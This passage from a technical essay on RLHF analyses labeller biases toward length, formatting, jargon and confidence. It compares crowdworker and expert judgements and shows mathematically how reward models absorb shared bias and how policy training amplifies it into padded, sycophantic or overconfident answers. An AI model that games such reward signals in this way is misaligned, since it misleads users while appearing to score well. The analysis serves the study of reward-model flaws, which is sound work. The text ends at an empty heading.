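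User feedback also helped reveal the problem. After two days of monitoring, OpenAI concluded that the model was not behaving as it wanted. The people who complained may not have been those who had liked the update in testing. But some users may have enjoyed individual replies and objected only once they noticed that the model agreed with everything. A rating of a single reply cannot record that objection.

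## Length and formatting

A labeller can see how long an answer is before reading it, so length is an even quicker cue than tone. People who discuss RLHF often say that crowdworkers are biased towards long answers. This combines three claims, listed here from best supported to least: that longer answers tend to win comparisons, that they win even when the extra text is useless, and that crowdworkers favour length more than researchers do.

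### How often the longer answer wins

Hosking and colleagues plotted their crowdworkers' quality scores against the number of words in each answer. Scores rose with length until repetition became a problem, and then fell, so the workers noticed at least one way a long answer can waste a reader's time.

Most of the other evidence comes from counting how often the longer of two texts won. Stiennon and colleagues did this with pairs of summaries from a single model, so the longer summary did not win merely because a better model had written it. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) counted wins in the contractors' comparisons from *WebGPT* and in Stack Exchange answers, which users rank with upvotes. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) used MultiPref, where two crowdworkers and two experts judged each pair, and counted a response as longer only if it had at least 1.5 times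 as many words as the other.

| Texts and judges | Longer text preferred |
|---|---|
| Reddit summaries from a small model, contractors | 54.4 ± 1.3% |
| Reddit summaries from a larger model, contractors | 56.9 ± 0.6% |
| News summaries, contractors | 62.4 ± 1.4% |
| *WebGPT* answers, contractors | 55.7% |
| Stack Exchange answers, users' upvotes | 59.6% |
| MultiPref responses of clearly different lengths, crowdworkers and experts | about 73% |

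Longer texts won more often than not in every row, but usually by a small margin. The MultiPref figure is probably higher partly because it leaves out pairs of similar length. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a comparison of human and AI judges on multilingual data, also found a slight lean towards longer answers, which grew with the difference in length up to about 100 words. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) found that in the comparisons Anthropic released from its 2022 project, the chosen response was on average only about three words longer than the rejected one. Some of those comparisons are about harmlessness, where a short refusal can be the better answer.

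Even a small preference for length can inflate a measured improvement if training makes outputs longer. Stiennon and colleagues kept only posts whose human-written summaries had between 24 and 48 tokens (words or word fragments), but their policies still learned to write longer summaries than people did. To find out how much this helped, they fitted a logistic regression to the human comparisons, which amounts to

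log-odds that A beats B = s(A) − s(B) + γ log(length of A / length of B).

Here s is a score for the policy that wrote each summary, and γ measures how strongly labellers responded to length. Setting the two lengths equal removes the last term and leaves the expected preference between summaries of the same length. This adjustment lowered the trained policies' win rate against the human-written summaries by about 5 percentage points, but the larger policy still won about 65% of the time. Length explained about a third of that policy's advantage over a model of the same size trained only to imitate human summaries.

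Those 5 points include the value of whatever the extra words said, so they are not a measure of bias. The trained policies had improved most on coverage, which is hard to improve without using more words. Results on news articles also suggest that the contractors cared about content, since extra text was worth more to them when a better model had written it. An extra 100 characters went with 0.87 more points on a seven-point quality scale for summaries by the larger trained policy, but only 0.30 more for somewhat shorter summaries by a model of the same size that had not learned to summarize.

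### Length without extra content

Longer answers are often better, which is the main objection to calling a preference for them a bias. In *JudgmentBench*, lawyers preferred the higher-quality of two pieces of legal work 66.9% of the time, and about two thirds of this 17-point advantage over chance was associated with length. *JudgmentBench* warns against reading that share as a bias, since good legal work covers edge cases and details, which take up space.

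Singhal and colleagues examined how much of the improvement from RLHF came from longer answers. They trained small Llama models on the *WebGPT* data, the Stack Exchange data and a set of conversations with automatically generated labels. On *WebGPT* questions, training increased the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens. They then sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each band. The average reward had risen by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within bands, so nearly all of the gain came from longer answers. The share of the gain that remained within bands was larger for the conversations (27%) and for Stack Exchange (53%).

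They also replaced the reward model with a formula that ignored everything except length:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

The reward is highest when an answer is exactly the target length, which was 156 tokens for *WebGPT*. Policies trained on this formula beat the starting model about as often as policies trained on a real reward model. The formula-trained policies won 56% of the time on *WebGPT* (versus 58% for those trained on the reward model), 59% on Stack Exchange (versus 58%), and 64% on the conversations (versus 63%).

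This experiment does not show that people overvalue length. The judges were language models imitating human labellers, and may themselves have been biased towards longer answers. Training on the formula also did more than pad the answers. On *WebGPT* questions, the trained model's answers averaged 118 tokens. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave an average of 141 tokens, but those answers won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for drifting from the starting model ruled out repetitive filler, so the policy had to become more descriptive to reach the target length. The experiment does show that these reward models added little to a simple length target.

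Ordinary comparisons cannot settle how much length is worth, however many a project collects. The project can use the labels to estimate only the sum of g, the gap between two responses according to the reference judgement, and b, the pool's shared bias. Ferrara and colleagues prove a version of this, in which the probability of every choice stays the same if a feature such as length is worth c more than previously assumed and every labeller's bias towards it is c smaller. Somebody therefore has to use grounds other than the labels to decide what length is worth.

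Matched pairs make this decision easier because the longer answer is the shorter one with padding designed to add nothing of value. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) built 100 matched pairs for each of five features: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For length, they had GPT-4o make an answer longer while changing nothing else, then make the result shorter again. They compared the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original, so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both. Three of the researchers judged the vagueness pairs, which required specialist knowledge. Three crowdworkers from Prolific judged each of the other pairs and explained their choices in writing.

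The crowdworkers preferred the longer version in only 33.7% of pairs, which suggests that crowdworkers do not favour length for its own sake and may mildly dislike it. They also disliked added jargon, choosing the version with it in 20.9% of pairs.

Their dislike of padding was not strong, though. After the researchers set aside ties and fully split votes, 89 length pairs remained, and the published agreement rate implies that all three workers agreed on only 14 of them. Some of the longer versions also changed more than length. One added phrases such as "muscular fortification" to a plain sentence about the benefits of exercise, so workers may have objected to the style. Working conditions may matter too, since these workers had three to four minutes for each pair and knew they would have to justify their choice. Workers as hurried as those on *Nano* may rely more on the amount of text.

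Preferences about formatting were much stronger. The models tested preferred the more structured version 89.5% of the time, and the reward models preferred it about as often as people did. But matched pairs are weaker evidence of bias here, because a list can make the same content easier to follow, whereas padding only takes longer to read. Whether the preference is a bias depends on what the reader needs. In MultiPref, responses with Markdown (the symbols that produce headings, bold text and lists) beat responses without it about 73% of the time, nearly the same rate as for long responses. Those pairs were not matched, so the formatted responses may also have been better in other ways.

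### When a model favours length more than people do

The reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, compared with 33.7% for the crowdworkers. The models chose the version with added jargon in 47.5% of pairs, compared with 20.9% for the crowdworkers. Averaged over the five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. The presence of a feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with those of a strong reward model. But for structure and sycophancy, reward models and people chose the altered version at similar rates.

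Random error in the human votes accounts for some of the 39.4%, since the workers so often split two to one. It does not explain why people and models leaned in opposite directions on length, because random error pulls a rate towards 50%. Without it, the workers would probably have chosen the longer version even less often.

The training data partly explain this. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from the dataset used to train these reward models. When only one response was structured, it won 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it won 54.4% of the time, even though crowdworkers disliked jargon when the rest of the answer stayed the same. In ordinary responses, jargon may come with expertise, and longer answers may contain more information.

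Suppose that the longer of two answers is also the more informative one in 80% of pairs, and that labellers always choose the more informative answer. These labellers have no length bias, but they choose the longer answer in 80% of pairs, so a model that uses only length will correctly predict 80% of their choices. Given a padded answer and a concise one with the same content, that model will score the padded one higher. This bias comes from training rather than from the labellers, so hiring more careful labellers would not remove it.

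The crowdworkers in this experiment were not the people whose choices had trained the reward models, which makes the comparison inexact. Stiennon and colleagues ran a cleaner test, in which labellers from their own pool edited summaries to improve them, and other labellers and the reward model then compared the edited versions with the originals. When the edit made a summary longer, the larger reward model preferred it about as often as people did (89.2% and 88.6%). When the edit made it shorter, the model preferred it less often than people did (66.0% against 76.2%). The paper's main text gives a slightly wider gap for shorter edits, 62.6% against 76.4%.

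*WebGPT* contractors preferred the longer answer only 55.7% of the time, but the reward model that Singhal and colleagues trained on their choices gave scores that had a correlation of 0.72 with length across answers to the same question. If scores and lengths are roughly normally distributed, the longer of two answers gets the higher score about 76% of the time (1/2 + arcsin(0.72)/π). Some increase is expected, because a model that had learned only that longer answers win slightly more often would always score the longer one higher. The results for the conversations are harder to explain this way, because the correlation between reward and length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62 after Singhal and colleagues removed comparisons until longer and shorter responses won equally often.

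Training can also affect two features differently when labellers favour them equally. Ferrara and colleagues trained models on MultiPref with direct preference optimization, which fits the model to the comparisons without a separate reward model. The smaller model's answers grew from an average of 289 tokens to 385, but the share containing Markdown rose only from 58% to 62%, a difference that could be due to chance. The strength of a preference in the labels therefore doesn't reliably predict how much training will change a model's answers.

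*PARIKSHA* found the opposite, with people preferring longer answers slightly more than AI judges did. However, the paper did not match the answers for content, so people may have been better at noticing when a longer answer contained more information.

### Crowdworkers and researchers compared

The claim that crowdworkers favour length more than researchers do is the weakest part of the usual account. Few projects have had both groups judge the same items and reported how each responded to length, and the best-known results do not support the claim.

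Stiennon and colleagues report that, given pairs of summaries from their small model, researchers chose the longer summary 55.5 ± 4.3% of the time, compared with 54.4 ± 1.3% for labellers. These rates do not visibly differ, but the researchers' rate is too imprecise to rule out a difference of several percentage points. The labellers were also trained and screened contractors, not crowdworkers.

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, had crowdworkers and experts judge the same answers and found a difference in the other direction. When judging helpfulness, the experts clearly favoured longer answers and the crowdworkers did so only slightly. Random error in the crowdworkers' judgments may explain this. On accuracy, their choices gave short correct answers an Elo rating of 963 and short answers with several major factual errors a rating of 955, which means the correct answer would win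 about 51% of the time. People who barely distinguish those two kinds of answer will probably show weak preferences about everything else, including length. The experts may also have been right that the longer answers were more helpful.

MultiPref could provide a better test. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) examined the 2,885 pairs on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts also agreed with each other. The crowdworkers and the experts chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these pairs. Jha does not report whether the crowdworkers usually chose the longer response.

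It would not be hard to find out whether researchers and crowdworkers differ in how much they favour longer responses. A bias that all labellers share cannot be identified from their labels, but Ferrara and colleagues prove that differences between labellers can be, as long as enough of them have judged the same pairs. A researcher could count how often MultiPref's experts and crowdworkers each chose the longer response, allowing for the noisier group's rate being closer to 50%. However, the experts are people who know the subject, not researchers who set a labelling task. A direct test would have researchers and crowdworkers judge the same padded and concise answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues came close, but they gave the length pairs only to crowdworkers and judged the vagueness pairs without them.

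## Crowds and experts judging the same items

Researchers and crowdworkers have rarely judged the same padded and concise answers, but crowds and experts have judged the same material in several other fields. If crowdworkers have biases that experts lack, their judgments should differ from experts' in a consistent direction in those fields too. Machine translation provides some of the best evidence because a professional translator can check a translation against the original.

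### Translators and crowdworkers

In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had crowdworkers and professional translators rate the same translations from a 2020 competition run by WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation. They used 1,418 short passages translated from English to German and 2,000 from Chinese to English. Each passage had ten translations, including three by humans for German and two for English. Crowdworkers and six professionals per language pair scored the translations from 0 to 6. Six other professionals marked every error they found, and a major error usually counted five times as much as a minor one.

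Both groups of professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation. Among the translations into German, the crowdworkers also ranked two human translations first. But among those into English, they ranked a machine translation first and one of the human translations seventh.

The table compares the gaps between average scores and omits the third German translation, which was unusual. "Strongest" and "weakest" refer to the professionals' ranking of the machines.

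| Gap on the 0–6 scale | Professionals | Crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| German: human translations over the average machine | 1.35 | 0.25 |
| German: strongest machine over the weakest | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| English: human translations over the average machine | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| English: strongest machine over the weakest | 0.14 | 0.21 |

The crowdworkers separated the strongest and weakest translations into English at least as clearly as the professionals did, but they scored people and machines almost the same. Random clicking would not explain this, because it would shrink all the gaps between their scores by the same factor. They could evidently judge quality, but gave little credit for whatever made the human translations better. Part of the reason may be that they had little room left on the scale, since they gave even the average machine about 5 out of 6.

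Freitag and colleagues suggest that crowdworkers prefer literal translations because these are easier to rate. Linguists produced the third German version by rewording an existing translation as much as possible. The professionals ranked it above every machine translation, while the crowdworkers put it fifth, just behind two machine translations, though their scores were too close for this to prove much. WMT's official raters put the same version last. For German, these raters were researchers and translators, so crowdworkers may not be the only people who undervalue free translations.

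*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020) summarizes a 2017 study by Castilho and colleagues that covered 11 languages. For every language pair, crowdworkers scored machine translations higher than professionals did on both accuracy and fluency. The crowdworkers also made very few changes when given the chance to correct the translations. Castilho and colleagues argued that people without training miss subtle faults and tend to accept a translation that is hard to fix. This leniency affects comparisons between translations if crowdworkers overlook more faults in the worse one, but not if it raises every score equally.

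Läubli and colleagues ran their own small test, in which two professional translators and three language technology researchers who were not translators ranked one human and two machine translations of 299 Chinese sentences. The gap between the two machine translations was 69% as large in the researchers' scores as in the translators', but the gap between the human translation and the better machine translation was only 37% as large. On this task, the researchers, whose judgement would normally serve as the reference, were less discerning than the translators.

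WMT now relies on professional annotators. Kocmi (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, reports that they marked errors and then scored each translation, and that they classified errors in more detail for two language pairs. For its 2026 competition, WMT (2026) planned to show raters the surrounding document and to have people evaluate every system except obvious failures.

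Professional raters can still miss many errors. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2025) compared three groups on the same English–Russian translations from WMT's 2024 competition. WMT's raters spent a median of 34 seconds on each translated passage and marked 0.65 errors on average. In-house evaluators using the same method took about two and a half minutes and marked 3.34. Expert translators using a more detailed method took over six minutes and marked 4.66. The groups differed in both qualifications and time, so the comparison cannot show which mattered more.

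More careful judging did not always favour the human translation. WMT's raters ranked it first by number and severity of errors, but the experts ranked it third, behind two machine translation systems. The experts' overall scores put it level with the best system. Popov and colleagues conclude that the best systems may now be more accurate than human translators, though still less fluent. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) presents an AI evaluator that finds errors as well as experts do, at about a twentieth of the cost.

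### A crowd that was mostly guessing

Crowdworkers can also be much less accurate than experts without any visible bias in one direction. In *LONGEVAL*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) needed people to check long summaries of science fiction stories. They screened applicants by showing them clauses from summaries and asking whether the story supported each one. They had altered half of the clauses, for example by adding a negation or swapping a name, so guessing would score 50%. Mechanical Turk workers scored 62%, although all of them had the site's "Master's" qualification and an approval rating of at least 90%. Upwork freelancers with professional writing experience scored 90%. Agreement (kappa) was 0.15 among the crowdworkers and 0.71 among the freelancers.

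If errors are independent and equally likely on altered and unaltered clauses, people with accuracy a should have a kappa of (2a − 1)². That gives 0.06 for the crowdworkers and 0.64 for the freelancers. Both groups agreed slightly more than this, perhaps because some clauses were harder than others. If the crowdworkers' errors were independent, a majority vote of about 27 crowdworkers would be as accurate as one freelancer.

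But crowdworkers can share a bias even when their agreement is low. Crowdworkers who accepted 90% of the sound clauses and 66% of the altered ones would also be right 62% of the time, with a kappa of only 0.08. Adding more of them would make the majority accept altered clauses more often. Krishna and colleagues do not say which kind of mistake was more common, so their crowdworkers may have made random errors or may have tended to accept whatever they read.

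### Opposite winners in MultiPref

MultiPref, which had two crowdworkers and two experts judge each pair, is closer to ordinary preference labelling. Jha found that the two pools chose opposite winners on 9.2% of the pairs where each pool was unanimous. This might seem to be the share of pairs on which crowdworkers and experts want different things.

However, pools this small can disagree as often by chance. Suppose that all four labellers have the same standards and that each has a 0.8 chance of choosing the better answer. Both members of a pool choose the better answer with probability 0.64 and the worse one with probability 0.04, so a pool is unanimous 68% of the time. Among pairs where both pools are unanimous, the share with opposite winners is

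2 × 0.64 × 0.04 / 0.68² = 0.111,

or about 11%. This assumes that every pair is equally hard. If everyone gets half of the pairs right and has a 0.6 chance on the rest, the share is still 9.1%.

MultiPref's labellers could also call a tie. The next table shows what would happen if every crowdworker and expert preferred the better answer 65% of the time, called a tie 20% of the time and preferred the worse answer 15% of the time.

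| | Calculated, with no difference between pools | MultiPref |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts disagree | 51.5% | 50.1% |
| Both pools are unanimous | 23.5% | 27.6% |
| Unanimous pools give different labels, counting ties | 23.2% | 23.6% |
| Unanimous pools choose opposite winners | 8.1% | 9.2% |

The match shows that random error could produce nearly all of the reported disagreement. Because the three percentages were picked to fit, however, it does not prove that the pools are alike.

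Jha also examined data from MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots, where the benchmark's authors and a group of recruited experts had judged the same answers. The two groups chose opposite winners on 8.5% of the 246 items where each group was unanimous. Crowdworkers and experts therefore chose opposite winners about as often as two groups with much more training did.

Jha's analysis does not include a check that reshuffles the labellers between the pools. On pairs where two of the four labellers chose A and two chose B, the two crowdworkers would agree a third of the time if the pools were interchangeable, because each labeller would be equally likely to side with any of the other three. An agreement rate well above a third on these pairs would show that the pools differ.

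Crowdworkers and experts could still differ only in how noisy their labels are. If crowdworkers choose the better answer 70% of the time and experts 90%, the two crowdworkers will agree with each other in about half of these pairs, even though everyone has the same standards. A project that finds a high share should therefore run the cosine test, which allows for noise in both pools. It should also check whether the answers the crowdworkers chose had something in common, such as being longer.

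### Same ranking, different choices

Disagreements over individual pairs can disappear when researchers use the labels to rank models. A ranking averages thousands of comparisons, so a pair on which only the crowdworkers favour a model can offset another on which only the experts do. Jha ranked MultiPref's six models separately with the experts' labels and the crowdworkers', and got the same order.

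Jha warns against taking much comfort from this. Changing the pool changed the models' win rates by −2.1 to +2.8 percentage points. Two models were only 0.8 points apart, and Jha estimates they had a 38% chance of swapping places. If ten models were spread evenly over the same range, there would be an 86% chance of at least one changing places, and with twenty models a change would be almost certain. A ranking can also hide a shared bias when the models hardly differ in the feature that labellers favour. If all six wrote equally long answers, even a strong preference for length would leave their order unchanged.

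Three AI judges agreed with the crowdworkers' majority more often than with the experts', by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. Jha suggests that the judges may have learned crowdworkers' preferences during training, but has not tested this. Another possible explanation is that the crowdworkers were more consistent than the experts, since a judge tends to agree more with a more consistent pool, but Jha does not report how often the two crowdworkers disagreed. The judges were also unreliable, reversing their choice on 24% to 45% of pairs when the answers appeared in the opposite order.

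An expert check on Chatbot Arena shows a similar contrast between rankings and individual choices. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) took 160 user votes from each of two match-ups, GPT-4-Turbo against Llama-2-13B and GPT-4-Turbo against GPT-3.5-Turbo. Graduate students then judged the same answers without seeing the models' names and checked facts with a search engine.

| | GPT-4-Turbo against Llama-2-13B | GPT-4-Turbo against GPT-3.5-Turbo |
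|---|---|---|
| User agreed with first expert | 72.8% | 73.8% |
| User agreed with second expert | 77.8% | 83.1% |
| Experts agreed with each other | 89.8% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4-Turbo's win rate, users | 81.2% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4-Turbo's win rate, experts | 89.4% and 86.9% | 82.5% and 89.4% |

Chiang and colleagues conclude that the votes are of decent quality and attribute most of the gap between users and experts to users' mistakes, including missed factual errors. Users also gave GPT-4-Turbo a smaller lead than the experts did, which is what random error would produce.

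Much of the agreement, though, comes from GPT-4-Turbo winning most of the time. If a user and an expert in the first match-up had each chosen it as often as the table shows, but without regard to the particular answers, they would have agreed 73% to 75% of the time, ignoring ties. This is close to the actual 72.8% and 77.8%. Users and experts agreed that GPT-4-Turbo was the better model, but hardly agreed about which of its answers were worse than its opponent's. Agreement in the second match-up was further above this baseline, which is 67% for the first expert and 71% for the second. The votes are better evidence about which model is stronger than about which of two particular answers is better.

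### Different preferences in fiction and long answers

Judgements of literary writing provide the clearest case of crowds and experts preferring different things. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), 28 writers from leading US creative writing programmes and three AI models followed identical instructions to imitate 50 well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. The writers then compared pairs of human and AI passages without knowing which was which, and none judged their own work. A crowd of 516 college-educated readers from Prolific also judged the pairs.

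To measure preferences on writing quality, Chakrabarty and colleagues divide the odds of choosing an AI passage by the odds of choosing a human one, so an odds ratio of 1 means no preference. The ratio was 0.13 among the writers, who chose the AI passage about 27% of the time, and 1.82 among the general readers, who chose it about 57% of the time. Random error could not have pushed the general readers' figure past 50%.

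The general readers had a kappa of only 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the writers. Kappa excludes agreement that follows from a pool's overall preferences, so a project that looked only at kappa might mistake a shared preference for noise. If every reader independently chose the AI passage 57% of the time on every pair, kappa would be zero despite the shared preference. The majority of 19 such readers, the number who judged each pair, would choose the AI passage about 74% of the time. Collecting more labels per pair would therefore move the majority choice further from the experts' choices.

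The disagreement does not mean that either group was wrong. The writers tended to reject passages that an AI detector flagged, partly because these contained more clichés, but the general readers did not mind them. The writers came from the same kinds of programme as the people whose work they judged, so they may have favoured a familiar style. The general readers are probably more like most book buyers. Both groups had to explain their choices in writing, so haste is a less likely explanation here than in ordinary crowdwork.

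Experts and crowds also seem to give different reasons for preferring long factual answers. In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired 13 experts in seven fields, including biology, economics and law, to compare answers to questions from Reddit. The experts spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question. The researchers then compared 50 of the experts' written explanations with 50 from the contractors who had labelled *WebGPT*'s answers.

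The experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and the contractors 20 times. Completeness decided the choice in 12 of the experts' explanations and 6 of the contractors'. The contractors cared more about whether an answer was concise and specific, which is easier to judge without knowing the subject. The two groups mentioned ease of understanding as a deciding factor equally often. If experts value completeness and contractors value brevity, experts may well choose longer answers than contractors do.

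This comparison is weaker than the others because the two groups judged different questions. The experts' explanations were also about three times as long, which left more room to mention accuracy. The experts did not share a single standard either, with kappa ranging from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history. Three fields had only one expert each, so they have no measure of agreement. Xu and colleagues found that experts often disagreed because they gave different weight to qualities such as completeness and accuracy. One expert's choice therefore does not reliably show what the whole profession would choose.

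### When the pools agree

Crowds and experts tend to agree when one option is plainly worse. Läubli and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which crowdworkers, with suitable quality control, evaluated machine translation about as well as the systems' developers. Those systems were much weaker than later ones, and many of their mistakes would have been obvious to any fluent reader. The crowdworkers were also compared with developers, who are not usually professional translators and may have missed the same subtle faults.

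Agreement between experts and non-experts can vary even within one project. Toral (2020), in *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation*, had translators and non-translators compare human translations with the best machine's output. From English to Russian, both groups preferred the human translation, the translators by 42% to 34% and the non-translators by 46% to 36%. From English to German, neither group had a clear preference. From German to English, both translators preferred the better of two human translations to the machine's, but the only non-translator preferred the machine's by 66% to 19%. That last result could reflect one person's taste, but the Russian result shows that non-translators do not always favour machine output.

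Better working conditions might also bring crowd and expert labels closer together. The experts who checked Chatbot Arena's votes spent three to five minutes on each pair and were told to look things up, while users could vote as quickly as they liked. Instructions alone may not be enough, since Hosking and colleagues told their crowdworkers to check facts and the workers still missed errors in confident answers. In most of these comparisons, the experts had more time or pay as well as more knowledge, so a project would have to give crowdworkers the same time and tools to measure how much of the gap is due to expertise.

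Improving the responses can also change whether the pools agree. Chakrabarty and colleagues trained a separate version of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 authors, which removed many of the clichés. Once the AI passages no longer had the faults that only the writers had minded, both pools preferred them to the human passages, the writers 58% of the time and the general readers 70%.

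## Why a reward model learns the bias of its labellers

Training a reward model averages out most of its labellers' random error but keeps their shared bias. The argument for this has four steps:

1. Training fits the reward model to the probabilities with which the pool makes its choices.
2. A shared bias changes those probabilities.
3. More labels from the same pool give a more precise estimate of those probabilities, but the probabilities themselves stay where they are.
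4. Training the policy makes high-scoring responses more common, including those that score too highly because of the bias.

The first three steps hold exactly for a reward model that can fit any set of scores and is trained on unlimited labels. Real reward models have limited capacity and data, and several objections to the argument are based on these limits.

### Fitting the pool's choices

Let P be the share of the pool that would choose A over B, and p̂ the reward model's prediction of that share. Averaged over many labels, the loss is

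L = −P log p̂ − (1 − P) log(1 − p̂).

The slope of the loss with respect to p̂ is −P/p̂ + (1 − P)/(1 − p̂), which is zero only when p̂ = P. Shapira and colleagues prove the same thing by splitting the loss into two parts, neither of which depends on which response is better. One part depends only on how evenly the pool divides, so training cannot change it. The other measures how far p̂ is from P and is zero when they match.

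A bias affects the loss through P. Suppose that the pool's log-odds of choosing A are

log[P/(1 − P)] = Δq + b·Δf.

Here Δq is A's lead in quality according to the reference judgement (the g of the earlier formula), and Δf is A's lead in some other feature, such as how confident it sounds. The pool's liking for that feature has strength b. Under the Bradley-Terry formula the log-odds equal r(A) − r(B), so the scores that fit these choices perfectly are

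r = q + b·f,

plus any constant. The fitted reward keeps the whole of b.

Suppose a cautious answer A is better than B by 0.4, and B is one unit more confident, so Δf = −1. Labellers who judge only quality choose A with probability 1/(1 + e^−0.4), or 60%. If they also like confidence with strength b = 0.8, the log-odds become 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and they choose A only 40% of the time. On these labels, a reward model that predicts 40% has an average loss of 0.673. A model that had learned the true quality and predicted 60% would have a loss of 0.754, so further training would push it towards preferring B, the worse answer.

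### Errors that cancel

Now suppose that the labellers have no bias, but that each label has a chance ε of coming out the wrong way round, whichever response the labeller preferred. The share of labels for A is then

(1 − ε)P + ε(1 − P) = (1 − 2ε)P + ε.

Subtracting one half from both sides shows that A's margin is multiplied by 1 − 2ε, so A stays ahead as long as ε is below one half. If 30% of labels flip, A's share falls from 60% to 54% and its lead in reward falls from 0.4 to about 0.16.

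Out of 100 labels, 60 would have gone to A. The flips change 18 of those to B and 12 of the other 40 to A, which leaves A with 54. In the biased case only 20 labels change, but they all change from A to B, so B wins with 60 labels.

Flips still make labelling more expensive, because the number of labels needed to identify the better answer with a given certainty grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2ε)², which is 6.25 when ε is 30%. If each label has a 60% chance of favouring A, a majority of 25 labellers picks A about 85% of the time. Flipping 30% of the labels lowers that chance to 54%, and it then takes about 160 labellers to pick A as reliably.

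Real error rates vary. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement than others. This variation alone does not change the winner of any pair, as long as flips on that pair are equally likely in both directions and their rate stays below one half. The winner can change when the flip rate depends on what the responses look like, which amounts to a shared bias. If a third of the labellers who would have chosen the cautious answer, A, switch to the confident one, and nobody switches the other way, A's share falls from 60% to 40%.

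### More labels, same target

When labellers share a preference for confidence, a majority vote among 25 of them picks the better answer only about 15% of the time, and a majority vote among 101 about 2%.

Since most comparisons get only one label, a reward model has to average across comparisons. It sees confident and cautious answers to thousands of different prompts and learns how much labellers favour confidence in general. If b were the only thing it had to learn, and the two answers typically differed by one unit, its estimate of b would have a standard error of roughly 0.07 after 1,000 comparisons and less than 0.01 after 65,000, the number that Stiennon and colleagues released. With more labels, the estimate would converge on 0.8, although the right value is zero. This averaging may explain why Anthropic's reward model agreed with researchers slightly more often than did the crowdworkers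 whose labels it was trained on.

Some projects collect several labels and train only on the majority's choice. This reduces random error, but it also exaggerates any bias in the pool. In the biased example, B leads by 0.4 in reward when the model trains on single labels. The lead rises to about 0.6 when it trains on the majority of three labels, and to about 1.7 with the majority of 25.

The earlier formula for correlated errors follows from the variance of an average. If each label has variance v and any two labels have correlation ρ, the sum of n labels has variance nv + n(n − 1)ρv. Dividing by n² gives the variance of their average, v[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n. The same variance would come from

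n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent labels. With ρ at 0.1, 100 labels count as about 9, and no number of labels can count as more than 1/ρ, or 10.

This effective number describes how precise an average is, but it can be a poor guide to how often a majority is right. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026), which models groups of voting agents, gives the example of agents who all copy a single vote some of the time and otherwise decide independently. If they copy 10% of the time, the correlation is 0.1. When each vote is right 60% of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 94% of the time, compared with 73% for a majority of nine independent votes. Correlated errors do more harm when they come from a bias that is always present.

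*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) compared the errors of nine AI judges from seven model families on a task where 100 people had labelled each item. The errors were so correlated that, by the same formula, the nine were equivalent to about two independent judges, and the panel did not do meaningfully better than its best member. Some of that correlation may come from items that are hard for every judge rather than from shared bias.

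### From reward to policy

Write η for the strength of the penalty on drifting from the starting model π₀ (the β of the earlier formula). At the optimum, r(y) − η log[π(y)/π₀(y)] has the same value for every response, because otherwise the policy could gain by moving probability from one response to another. Rearranging gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/η).

In the example, the biased reward scores the confident answer 0.4 higher. If the starting model writes the two answers equally often and η is 0.2, the trained policy will write the confident answer e^(0.4/0.2), or about 7.4, times as often as the other. That is 88% of the time, although the labellers chose it 60% of the time. Without the bias, the same training would have produced the better answer 88% of the time.

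A much smaller lean can have a large effect if the penalty is weak. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that moving a pair's labels from an even split to 53/47 changes the fitted reward gap by about 0.12. With the penalty coefficient η at 0.05, the value Stiennon and colleagues used in their largest run, this multiplies the odds between the two responses by e^2.4, or about 11. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk stress that this describes an ideal optimum, and that the actual change depends on the model, the training procedure and the other available responses.

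A feature that varies continuously shows the effect across all of a model's answers. Suppose that confidence f has a standard normal distribution under the starting model and is unrelated to quality. The reweighting multiplies its density by exp(bf/η), and

exp(−f²/2) · exp(bf/η) ∝ exp(−(f − b/η)²/2).

This is another normal curve with the same spread, but its mean has moved from 0 to b/η, so halving the penalty η doubles the shift. With b = 0.8 and η = 1, the average answer becomes 0.8 standard deviations more confident, and 79% of answers are more confident than the old average.

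Quality improves as well. If it also has a standard normal distribution, its mean rises by 1/η, so a policy trained on biased labels can be much better than the starting model. But some of the policy's KL divergence from the starting model comes from the bias, so for a given divergence, quality rises by only 1/√(1 + b²) times as much as it would with an unbiased reward, or 78% as much when b is 0.8. Researchers may therefore prefer the trained policy to the starting model and still find that it sounds overconfident.

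The normal curve becomes unrealistic when the penalty is very weak. With η at 0.05, the formula predicts a shift of 16 standard deviations. Stiennon and colleagues measured a KL divergence of 14, which would limit the shift to √28, or about 5.3 standard deviations, even if the policy had changed nothing else.

### When training amplifies agreement

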